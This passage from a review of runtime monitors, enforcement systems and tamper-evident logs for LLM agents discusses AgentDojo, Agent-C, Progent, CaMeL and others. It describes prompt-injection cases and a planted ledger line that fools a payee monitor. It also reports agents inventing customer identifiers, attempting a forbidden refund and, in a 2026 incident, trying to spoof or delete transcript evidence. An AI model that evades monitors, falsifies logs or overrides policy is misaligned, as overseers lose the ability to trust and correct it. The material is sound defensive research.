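An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself, so it could help only if a gate was holding that call. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

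The main AgentDojo recordings come from GPT-4o, an old model, so they test monitors rather than current agents. A monitor has to recognise a bad transfer whichever model requested it, but its scores depend somewhat on the model. Across AgentDojo recordings from 22 model versions, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and firing on benign cases ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

### Errors in naming the events

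Errors are more likely to arise when a script classifies actions as "transfers" or "approvals" than in MonPoly's later check of the rule. MonPoly's standard engine, a second engine with a machine-checked proof of correctness, an independent monitor called DejaVu and the team's own program all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. MonPoly was also fast enough, processing at least 52,000 events per second on the STAC log.

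Kekatos and colleagues found such an error in their own work. Their list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", and the script looked for it anywhere in a tool's name. Because "Slack" contains "ack", the script recorded an approval whenever an agent invited someone to a Slack workspace or removed someone from one, and the rules stopped firing for the rest of the run. This affected 595 calls. Fixing it and a similar problem with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

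Some uncertainty remains after the fix. The script's main class for a tool matched a human label for 47 of 54 tools. Under three alternative ways of classifying tools, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign firing from 26.0% to 43.9%. Schneider foresaw the general difficulty. His rule against sending after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of those may be hard to find. Anyone reviewing a formula should therefore also review the code that produces its events. Turning a prose policy into the right formula is a separate source of error.

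### Tying the rule to a particular payee

The payee rule depends on the run's history in a way that the general financial rule, on these recordings, does not. On GPT-4o's banking runs, replacing the general rule with the payee rule had the following effect:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without prior approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Any transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

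A similar rule for email flags messages to anyone who hasn't appeared in the user's directory data. It lowered the false-alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also lowered the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The banking improvement is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the fall from 44.0% to 24.0% means 6 alarms instead of 11, and the confidence intervals overlap. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models' recordings. Across the 22 model versions, the median fall in the alarm rate on harmless runs was 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The rate fell for 20 models and stayed the same for two. It could not have risen for any of them, because every transfer that breaks the payee rule also sets off the general one. The informative result is that the alarms removed came disproportionately from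 harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues summarise the trade-off by dividing the detection rate by the benign firing rate. For banking, this ratio rose from 1.80 to 2.92, so the payee rule is about three times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a harmless run. That is still too low for automatic blocking if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, the rule would raise about 240 false alarms per thousand runs and have a 70% chance of catching the attack. The rule could be quite practical for a company whose agent almost always pays established suppliers, because it would raise fewer false alarms.

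### What the recordings leave out

Temporal logic should help most with rules about approval and timing, but the three benchmarks can barely test such rules. Explicit approvals appear in none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo (a total that includes 96 runs without usable tool calls), in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and in 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. The benchmarks record the order of calls but not their real times, so a monitor can check that an approval came before an action but not that it came within the last day.

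Better logging alone wouldn't supply the approvals, because the user in AgentDojo writes one message and then has no chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent has to ask the user before changing a booking or an order. The user writes about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of the runs contain a clear permission before the agent makes a change. But τ-bench has no attacks. A benchmark with its conversations and AgentDojo's attacks would be a much better test, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend building one.

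In the meantime, they wrote their own logs to test timed rules. One rule allows an export only if the user gave consent within the last 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export made 48 hours after consent. These results confirm that the logic can express the rule and that MonPoly applies it correctly, but they don't show how well timed rules catch real attacks.

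Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should carry twelve fields:

| Fields | What they let a rule check |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether an approval is recent, or actions come too fast |
| actor, source | Who acted, and where the information came from |
| tool, action | What kind of action it was |
| object, recipient | Which file or account it affected |
| approval_id | Whether an approval covers this particular action |
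| session_id | Whether a contact already existed before this session |
| state_before, state_after | What the action changed |
| trust_domain | Whether a value came from a trusted system or from outside text |

The benchmarks already record the tool and action, and some of the objects and recipients. They don't record real timestamps, approval or session identifiers, before-and-after states, or trust domains. According to Kekatos and colleagues, a harness has all twelve values when it calls a tool, so recording them would take little extra work. That seems right for most of the fields, but the state before and after an action may be harder to get when the action happens on another company's servers.

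### When an attacker can write part of the history

When a rule depends on past actions, an attacker has a reason to falsify the record of them. The payee monitor treats an account as known if it appears in text that looks like a transaction record, and outsiders write some of the text in a trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by taking each recording of a successful attack that the monitor had flagged and adding one line that named the attacker's account and looked like a genuine record. The added line reversed the verdict in 94.0% of the 403 flagged banking runs, and in 99.0% of 203 runs in the equivalent test of the email rule. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose reversed no verdicts, because the monitor relied on the format of the text.

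No model was running in this experiment, so the planted line affected only the monitor. Schneider's account of enforcement assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program did, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The first assumption failed here because the planted line made the input false, even though the monitor's code was untouched.

One might respond by trusting only text that arrives as a tool's result. This doesn't work, because an email also reaches the agent as the result of a tool that reads email. The email rule already accepted directory entries only from tool results, and the planted line still defeated it almost every time. What does separate a genuine record from a planted one is that the genuine record answers a question the agent asked. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the definition of a known payee to

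known(p) ↔ ● (lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p)),

where ● means "at the previous step" and ○ means "at the next step". An account p becomes known only if the agent has just issued a lookup t and p comes back in the result of that lookup. With this definition, the planted line reversed none of the verdicts. The monitor still flagged the same 403 attacks and the same 6 harmless runs as before, so the protection cost nothing on these recordings.

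Without an attacker, the weak and strong definitions gave identical results on every measure. A company that tests its monitor only on ordinary traffic, or on attacks that target the model alone, could not tell which definition its monitor uses. It needs tests in which someone tries to deceive the monitor as well as the model.

The new definition protects only against the kind of planting that Kekatos and colleagues tried. It would fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or take over the system that answers it. Even a genuine answer shows only that an account is in the bank's records. The payee rule counts past senders as known, although a company may have received money from someone it never decided to pay. Kekatos and colleagues suggest also requiring that a trusted contact predate the session, that an approval name the exact payee and amount, and that any new payee be explicitly confirmed.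 They couldn't test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

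## Blocking unsafe actions and completing the task safely

A company could stop every fraudulent payment by blocking all payments, but then its agent would never pay an invoice. A fair test of enforcement therefore has to count finished tasks as well as blocked attacks. The safe success rate does this. For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed task i correctly and 0 if it didn't, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it broke a safety rule during the task and 0 if it didn't. Then

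safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

If an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 70, its success rate is 70% and its safe success rate is 50%. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) calls the 20-point difference "unsafe success".

### Rules triggered by an event

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing enforcement rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The payment to the son goes through, but if the agent picks a new colleague also called Bob, it must wait for the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine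 its plan.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs in response. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was told to write. Reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task but also lowered the completion rate for safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios.

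These are good results for known hazards. They are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described in advance, because Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. When a rule requires the user's input, the agent also has to wait for the user to respond.

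### Checking a call while the model writes it

AgentSpec waits for the model to propose an action. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, works inside the process that generates the call. One of its rules concerns a shop's customer-service agent. The agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it found owns that order. Enforcement works as follows:

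1. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C reads any outside data that the rules refer to, such as the order's owner.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true, then checks it.
4. If the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the text of the call and has the model generate another.
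5. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message for it to read before its next attempt.

In Bauer and colleagues' terms, Agent-C allows a call unless the verdict would be "false". It also discards the call if the solver runs out of time, so it fails closed. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose the probabilities that this kind of regeneration needs, so Agent-C has to request the whole call again from those models, which uses more text. Using this cruder method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reduced safe success on retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5%, though the model still broke no rules.

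The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 tasks they added in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Across these tests, GPT-5's conformance to the policy rose from 83.7% to 100%. Its task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6% according to the paper's summary. In the separate results, it rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks.

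In this study, a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, so GPT-5 may have completed much the same tasks as before, but in permitted ways. The 100% is also expected from the design, since a call that would break one of the encoded rules never runs. The adversarial tasks show more clearly what enforcement adds. In one of them, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this refund although its instructions prohibited it. Across the adversarial retail tasks, the model carried out the harmful action in 29.4% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both 2025 models, and newer ones may need less correction.

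This enforcement costs much more time than AgentSpec's checks. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds for the unrestricted agent. (Dantas and colleagues list Agent-C's overhead as unquantified, but the paper does report it.)

### Warning before a rule is broken

A series of individually permitted actions can lead to a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot is allowed to turn on the stove and to go to the front door for a package. A monitor that waits until the ten minutes have passed detects the violation too late to prevent it.

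ProbGuard estimates the risk in advance. An expert chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. For instance, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 recorded steps, which gives a probability of 16.85%. Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. From the chain, ProbGuard calculates

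P_safe(s) = the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, starting from s,

and intervenes when P_safe(s) falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the run, or add a warning to the model's prompt and let it reconsider. With GPT-4o-mini controlling a simulated robot, the results were:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop when P_safe < 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
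| Stop when P_safe < 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn when P_safe < 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work. The warning balanced safety and usefulness better, keeping about four-fifths of the completed tasks and preventing about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. However, the model can ignore a warning and take the unsafe action anyway.

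The ProbGuard researchers also tested their monitor on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than one second of warning. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test run. That makes its warnings useless, so only the results at θ = 0.3, the lowest threshold, are encouraging. Each check took about 101 milliseconds for driving and less than 50 for the household robot, where ProbGuard had calculated the probabilities beforehand.

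### Restricting privileges and data flow

The systems discussed so far need someone to describe what is unsafe. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead describes what the task needs and blocks everything else. Its policy lists the permitted tools and arguments, and changes during the run.

In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so a language model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule in the policy permits sending email, so Progent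 blocks the call, and the agent then posts its summary.

An attacker might also fool the model that proposes the policy changes. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to compare each new policy with the old one, and applies the new policy automatically unless it adds permissions, in which case the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both benchmarks, and only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

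The approver must still judge each request, because the legitimate request for Slack access and the attacker's request for permission to send email both originate in text that a tool returned. Someone who approves every request gets no protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that restricting tool calls does not address attacks on the agent's text output. For example, an injected email could still make the agent post a false summary to the right person. The paper adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

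CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a planning model that never sees what the tools return and a second model that reads this untrusted content but makes no decisions. For the invoice, the planner might write a short program that reads the invoice, finds the supplier's account in past transactions and pays that account. The forged email cannot add a step to this program because the planner never reads it.

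The email can still supply false data, such as an inflated amount. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and checks tool calls accordingly, so a company could forbid payments to any account number taken from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible handling of types and errors makes it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow. The separation also makes some legitimate work awkward, such as following Alice's to-do list, an email that is supposed to determine what the agent does next.

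Unlike training a model to resist injection, neither Progent nor CaMeL relies on the model to recognise an attack.

### Guarantees for one step and for a whole task

Wang and colleagues define exactly how AgentSpec applies a rule to each event, but they don't prove that a whole run will be safe. Agent-C comes with two theorems. The first is that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after Agent-C releases another call. The second is that every run that ends normally complies from start to finish. The second theorem matters for rules such as "close every file you open", which an agent can break by finishing too early. If the model stops before meeting such an obligation, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

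Progent's guarantee also holds for the whole run, but it concerns permissions. The set of calls the agent may make cannot grow without approval, whatever text the agent reads, but a harmful call within that set can still go through.

ProbGuard proves that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is very likely to be close to the true one. The paper calculates that this takes at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household robot. Its experiments used 30, so the guarantee didn't apply to the models tested. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects the risk.

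All of these guarantees hold only if the rules are right and no action bypasses the check, which Ferrando's four conditions for preventing every violation also require. None of them ensures that the agent will finish its task.

### Language models as monitors

No solver can decide whether a message "identifies a patient", so the usual monitor for a policy that depends on meaning is another language model. It can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but it makes mistakes, and no theorem limits how many. An average error rate can also mislead, because an attacker will look for inputs on which the monitor fails.

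The Agent-C experiments included a monitor of this kind, DynaGuard, which judged calls against the written policy. With Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks, the results were:

| Enforcement | Conformance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard made the agent follow the policy more often but complete far fewer tasks safely. It also missed plain violations. In one run, it let the agent open a customer's order before confirming who she was. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DynaGuard, because most of these rules concern the sequence of calls or the values in a database, which a program can check exactly. But it does show that a language model is a poor choice for such rules.

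Meta uses a combined system, LlamaFirewall, in production. According to Dantas and colleagues, it looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and scans generated code for security flaws. It reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%, but the rate in Meta's own traffic could be quite different.

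An attacker's text can also manipulate the monitor that reads it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor that borrows CaMeL's separation of roles, so that one role reads the untrusted content and another decides the verdict. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model used as both agent and monitor may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to review it.

### The verifier tax

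Sah and colleagues tested that arrangement by comparing a plain agent with one in which a single model took turns as planner, actor and verifier, on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The verifier read each proposed action before it ran and could reject it with an explanation, after which the actor tried again. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal. Sah and colleagues used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran every task three times in each arrangement, for 2,970 runs in total. A script then audited the logs for violations.

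In the best case, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The safe success rates for the plain agent and for the one whose verifier had the policy's rules were:

| Model and domain | Plain agent | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
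| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise this finding as "enforcement reduces" safe success. These figures don't support that wording, because safe success was close to zero without a verifier and didn't fall in any of the four settings when one was added. The tax that Sah and colleagues measured is extra computation. Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text but completed almost no additional tasks safely.

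Sah and colleagues attribute most of the unsafe successes to "integrity leaks", in which the model makes up an identifier. In one retail run, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's system accepted this, and the agent completed the task without establishing who the customer was. The audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

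A simple explanation for the leaks is that these models readily make up identifiers and the verifier seldom noticed. Dantas and colleagues instead explain them as a reaction to blocking, in which the agent finds the legitimate route closed and looks for another, but the John Doe run had no verifier, so nothing had been blocked. In the runs that had one, the verifier rejected proposals only a little more than once per run on average. If it had caught 94.1% of everything the audit counted, the audit could not have found a violation in nearly every retail run, so the two figures must measure different things. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty establishing where an identifier came from.

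The agents' poor recovery after a rejection also contributed. In one successful case, the verifier rejected a flight change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. The agent apologised, asked for the missing details and finished the task. But Sah and colleagues estimate that the agent found no safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. Allowing more retries would hardly have helped, since only 28 runs reached the limit of three. Still, rejection alone did not make most otherwise successful runs fail. Runs with only verifier rejections succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no errors or rejections.

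### Why Agent-C's result was different

Agent-C improved safe success on the same benchmark tasks, so blocking doesn't inevitably produce the pattern that Sah and colleagues found. Their study and the Agent-C study differ in several ways:

| | Agent-C | Sah and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A solver applying formal rules | The same language model that acts |
| What it can consult | The trace and the shop's database | The text of the conversation |
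| After repeated rejections | The call does not run | The last proposal runs |
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 (8B to 32B) | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Agent-C raised safe success on retail tasks from 11.3% to 42.1% for Qwen3-8B, which is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B. Access to the database probably matters more. Under Agent-C's rule, an agent logged in as John Doe still couldn't open the real customer's order, because John Doe doesn't own it.

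The studies also count violations differently. Sah and colleagues' audit counts any identifier that the agent didn't retrieve from the system as a violation, even if the verifier had no rule about it. An agent under Agent-C could in principle use such an identifier and still conform fully to the rules its developers had encoded. A proper comparison would run both systems with the same models and apply the same audit to both sets of logs.

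As a remedy, Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. This would bring their design closer to Agent-C. The check is a structural policy much like the payee rule, and it would need the same protection against planted text.

Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade of certainty to both the verifier tax and the 100% conformance of rule-based enforcement, meaning that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. The verifier tax rests on one study of one benchmark, and the conformance claim on two studies in narrow settings. Even after a supplementary search that ran to the end of August 2026, Dantas and colleagues knew of no independent replication of the verifier tax. The search found a related result from a benchmark with web, mobile and robot tasks, where the best agent completed fewer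 than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. No monitor was blocking actions in that test, so the result confirms that completing tasks safely is hard but doesn't show that enforcement makes it harder.

Dantas and colleagues recommend that operators measure safe success as well as the share of actions that conform. The verifier-tax study also suggests that a program separate from the verifier should do the measuring. The study's verifier appeared to catch nearly everything, and only a separate program that audited the logs found the failures.

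## Action logs and who writes them

The script that audited Sah and colleagues' runs could find what the verifier had missed because the logs contained the identifiers the agents had used. An auditor investigating a disputed payment months later also depends on a log, but the company under investigation usually controls the program that wrote it. The auditor needs the log to contain the facts the rule depends on, and needs some reason to believe it.

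### What a usable entry contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder whose entries have eight parts. For the invoice payment, they would contain:

| Part | Content for the invoice payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The transfer that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that the gate checked, their version and the verdicts |
| Human approval | Who approved the payment, when, and what the approval request looked like |
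| Execution | The request that actually went to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's confirmation or error message |
| Context provenance | Hashes (short fingerprints) of the email and the transaction history that the model had read |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and the payment tool |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that asked for the payment, and the authority it passed on |

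The log needs separate fields for the intended action and the executed one, because a person could approve a payment of $400 and the harness could then send $4,000. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its format differs between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check on one harmful action. A keyword search of plain text returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a query on the policy field returned just the relevant entry. They planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation might show a smaller difference.

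Commercial products record some of this. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, a session record for either product holds the prompts, responses, tool-call contents, user's identity and timestamps. The beta version doesn't cover Claude Code on the web, or sessions on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The ordinary audit-log export, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, gives only the identifiers of chats and projects. Customers have to export titles and content separately, so a company that kept only the audit log couldn't show what anyone had asked for in a chat.

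### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to deliver, which is a verdict naming an action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and how well protected the evidence is. Each part of the verdict gives one dimension of auditability:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields present for each logged action |
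| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
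| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

The metrics come in pairs because a bad log can score well on one of them. A log that lists every payment without the payees or amounts has perfect coverage of actions but almost none of the fields an auditor needs. Two logs may each cover 90% of a run's phases even though one is missing a single step and the other a thousand.

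Nian and colleagues call a run auditable only if it meets a threshold on every dimension, so strong signatures can't make up for missing approvals. They offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable and mean quite different things.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

For a set of structural policies Π and a log L, the share of decidable rules is

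|{π ∈ Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|,

where ⊥ means "undecidable from this log". Suppose a company has three rules for payments. No payment may exceed $10,000, the payee must already appear in the account data, and someone other than the requester must approve. Its log contains:

- 10:02, Maria requests a payment of $2,400 to account S.
- 10:05, approval received.
- 10:06, the agent pays $2,400 to account S.

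The log also holds the account data, so an auditor can check the limit and the payee. The approval rule is undecidable because the entry at 10:05 doesn't identify the approver. The log would be the same whether Maria approved her own request, which would break the rule, or a colleague approved it, which would comply. In Ferrando's terms, the log is an insufficient observation for the approval rule. The share of decidable rules is 2/3, and logging more payments in the same format would not raise it.

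Nian and colleagues prove that whenever a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the verdict is ⊥. This follows almost immediately from their definition, which counts a rule as decidable only when the log contains every field the rule requires. The definition is slightly too strict, because if a complete log contained no approval for a payment, the auditor could call the payment a violation without knowing who approves payments.

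Recording more fields need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a program from their own group that holds each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed log entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is clearly acceptable. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks, along with 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results are good, but the group was measuring its own tool and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. It is still unknown whether the logs would settle a real dispute, especially since Aegis records which component made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

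### Building a tamper-evident log

A company could change an ordinary log file after a dispute began, and nobody could tell. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. A designer can build one in five steps:

1. **Fix the form of each entry.** The log relies on a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and a change of one character gives a completely different result. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that two systems can therefore compute different hashes for the same event if they arrange its data differently. They need a single canonical format.
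2. **Chain the entries.** The hash for entry eᵢ is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), starting from a fixed value h₀. Each hash thus depends on every entry before it.
3. **Sign the latest hash.** The logger signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't sign a replacement log, but the company that holds the key can.
4. **Group entries into a Merkle tree.** The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the logger supplies d and H(a, b), and the auditor recomputes the root from these and the entry itself. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.
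5. **Give a checkpoint to someone else.** The logger regularly sends its latest hash or root to a party it doesn't control.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one payment without reading the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events. The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing any earlier entries.

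A four-entry example shows what the chain and the checkpoint add. The hashes are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the inbox | 3f |
| 2. Agent looks up past transactions | a2 |
| 3. Agent pays $2,400 to account A | 91 |
| 4. Agent emails a receipt | c7 |

That evening the company sends "c7" to its auditor. Suppose an employee later changes account A in entry 3 to the supplier's account, S. Recomputing the hash from a2 and the new text gives 5d, which doesn't match the stored 91, so the chain reveals the edit. If the employee also replaces 91 with 5d, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash should now be e0.

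A more careful employee replaces both hashes. The chain is now 3f, a2, 5d, e0, which is consistent, so checking the log by itself doesn't reveal the change. The auditor can still detect it because the checkpoint is c7 and the log now ends in e0.

Now suppose that nobody edits the log, but the agent makes another payment through a shell command that the harness doesn't log. The log still has its four original entries and ends in c7, and every hash, signature and checkpoint is correct. It has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, but it lacks completeness, because it omits a relevant action.

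Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees fixed this. Only an outside checkpoint exposed a fork, in which a logger keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. The full system added about 48 microseconds per event, much less than Aegis, which also evaluates policies.

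Anyone who takes over the logging machine can still rewrite entries recorded since the last checkpoint and write false ones from then on. Frequent checkpoints shorten the exposed period, which lasts 100 seconds at one event per second and one checkpoint per hundred events. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain and estimate the cost for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed on one beforehand, which a company and its auditor can normally do. Operators of Kodathala's gateway can choose to copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage that prevents changes.

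Agents may also tamper with the logs themselves. Brömme cites an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few successful demonstrations of spoofed tool calls. A checkpoint outside the agents' reach would expose later edits to the entries it covered, but not entries that were already false when the logger computed the hash.

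Descriptions of such logs sometimes confuse integrity with completeness. According to *Mandato*, an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify both without trusting the operator. This holds for the sequence of entries, because a removed entry would leave a gap, but not for actions that never reached the logger. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that seals on an operator's own entries cannot establish that its agent complied with a rule.

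### Records with only one writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record whose completeness and truth an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one, though three kept an append-only log that only the framework itself wrote. A language model did the auditing and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human judges settled the one disagreement in favour of the original verdict, but they didn't check the other fifteen. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

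They then tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the record of aider, a coding harness, and modifying aider to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it was computed over the false record.

Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with GPT-5.5 and found calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, for a total of 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%). Almost all of the missing calls were ones SWE-agent had rejected, so they had no effect. But an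 auditor checking what the agent had tried to do would get the wrong answer from a file that looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

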